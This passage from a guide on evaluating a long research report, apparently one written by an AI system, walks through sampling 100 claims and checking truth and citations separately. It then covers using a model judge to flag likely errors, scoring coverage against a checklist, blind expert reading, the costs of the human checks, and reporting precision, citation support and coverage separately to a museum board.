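Checking 25 claims gives little protection, since one time in four it would find no errors in this report. A sample of 100 is a reasonable compromise.

3. **Check truth and citations separately.** For each sampled claim, the checker opens the cited page and then looks for independent evidence. Suppose the results are:

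   | | Cited page supports it | Cited page doesn't support it |
   |---|---|---|
   | True | 84 | 11 |
   | False | 2 | 3 |

Precision is 95% and citation support is 86%. The two false claims with good citations repeat errors in their sources, so a citation check alone would have passed them. The rough formula gives 4 to 16 false claims in the whole report, but it is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives 5 to 19.

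About five of the 100 unchecked claims are probably false too. A model judge could help find them. If it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, it will flag about nine claims, four of which are false. A person then has nine claims to check instead of 100, but about one false claim will probably remain.

4. **Mark the coverage.** Two people independently compare the report with the list. Suppose it covers 14 of the 20 points, including six of the eight essential ones, and says nothing about the heritage rules or insurance. Its coverage is 70%, and the board can't yet make a decision, however accurate the rest is.

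5. **Have experts read it blind.** A museum manager and a building conservator each read the whole report alongside another on the same question, perhaps by a consultant. Both reports have the same plain format and no authors' names, and the two experts read them in opposite orders. They don't see the results of the other checks. They note whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, where sections contradict each other, what gets too much or too little space, and what they would need to know before acting on it. If they disagree, the board should see both opinions, because the disagreement may be about the decision itself.

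The reading is probably the cheapest part of the human work. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts took about 90 minutes to read, mark and rank three shorter answers, and earned $31 an hour on average. Even at five times that rate, two senior specialists working three hours each would cost about $930. Checking 100 claims would cost $1,000 at the $10 per statement that WikiCrow's graders received.

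The board should get the three results, 95%, 86% and 70%, separately, along with the experts' notes. If it saw only the average, 84%, it could think the report was good and not learn that the report never mentions the heritage rules.
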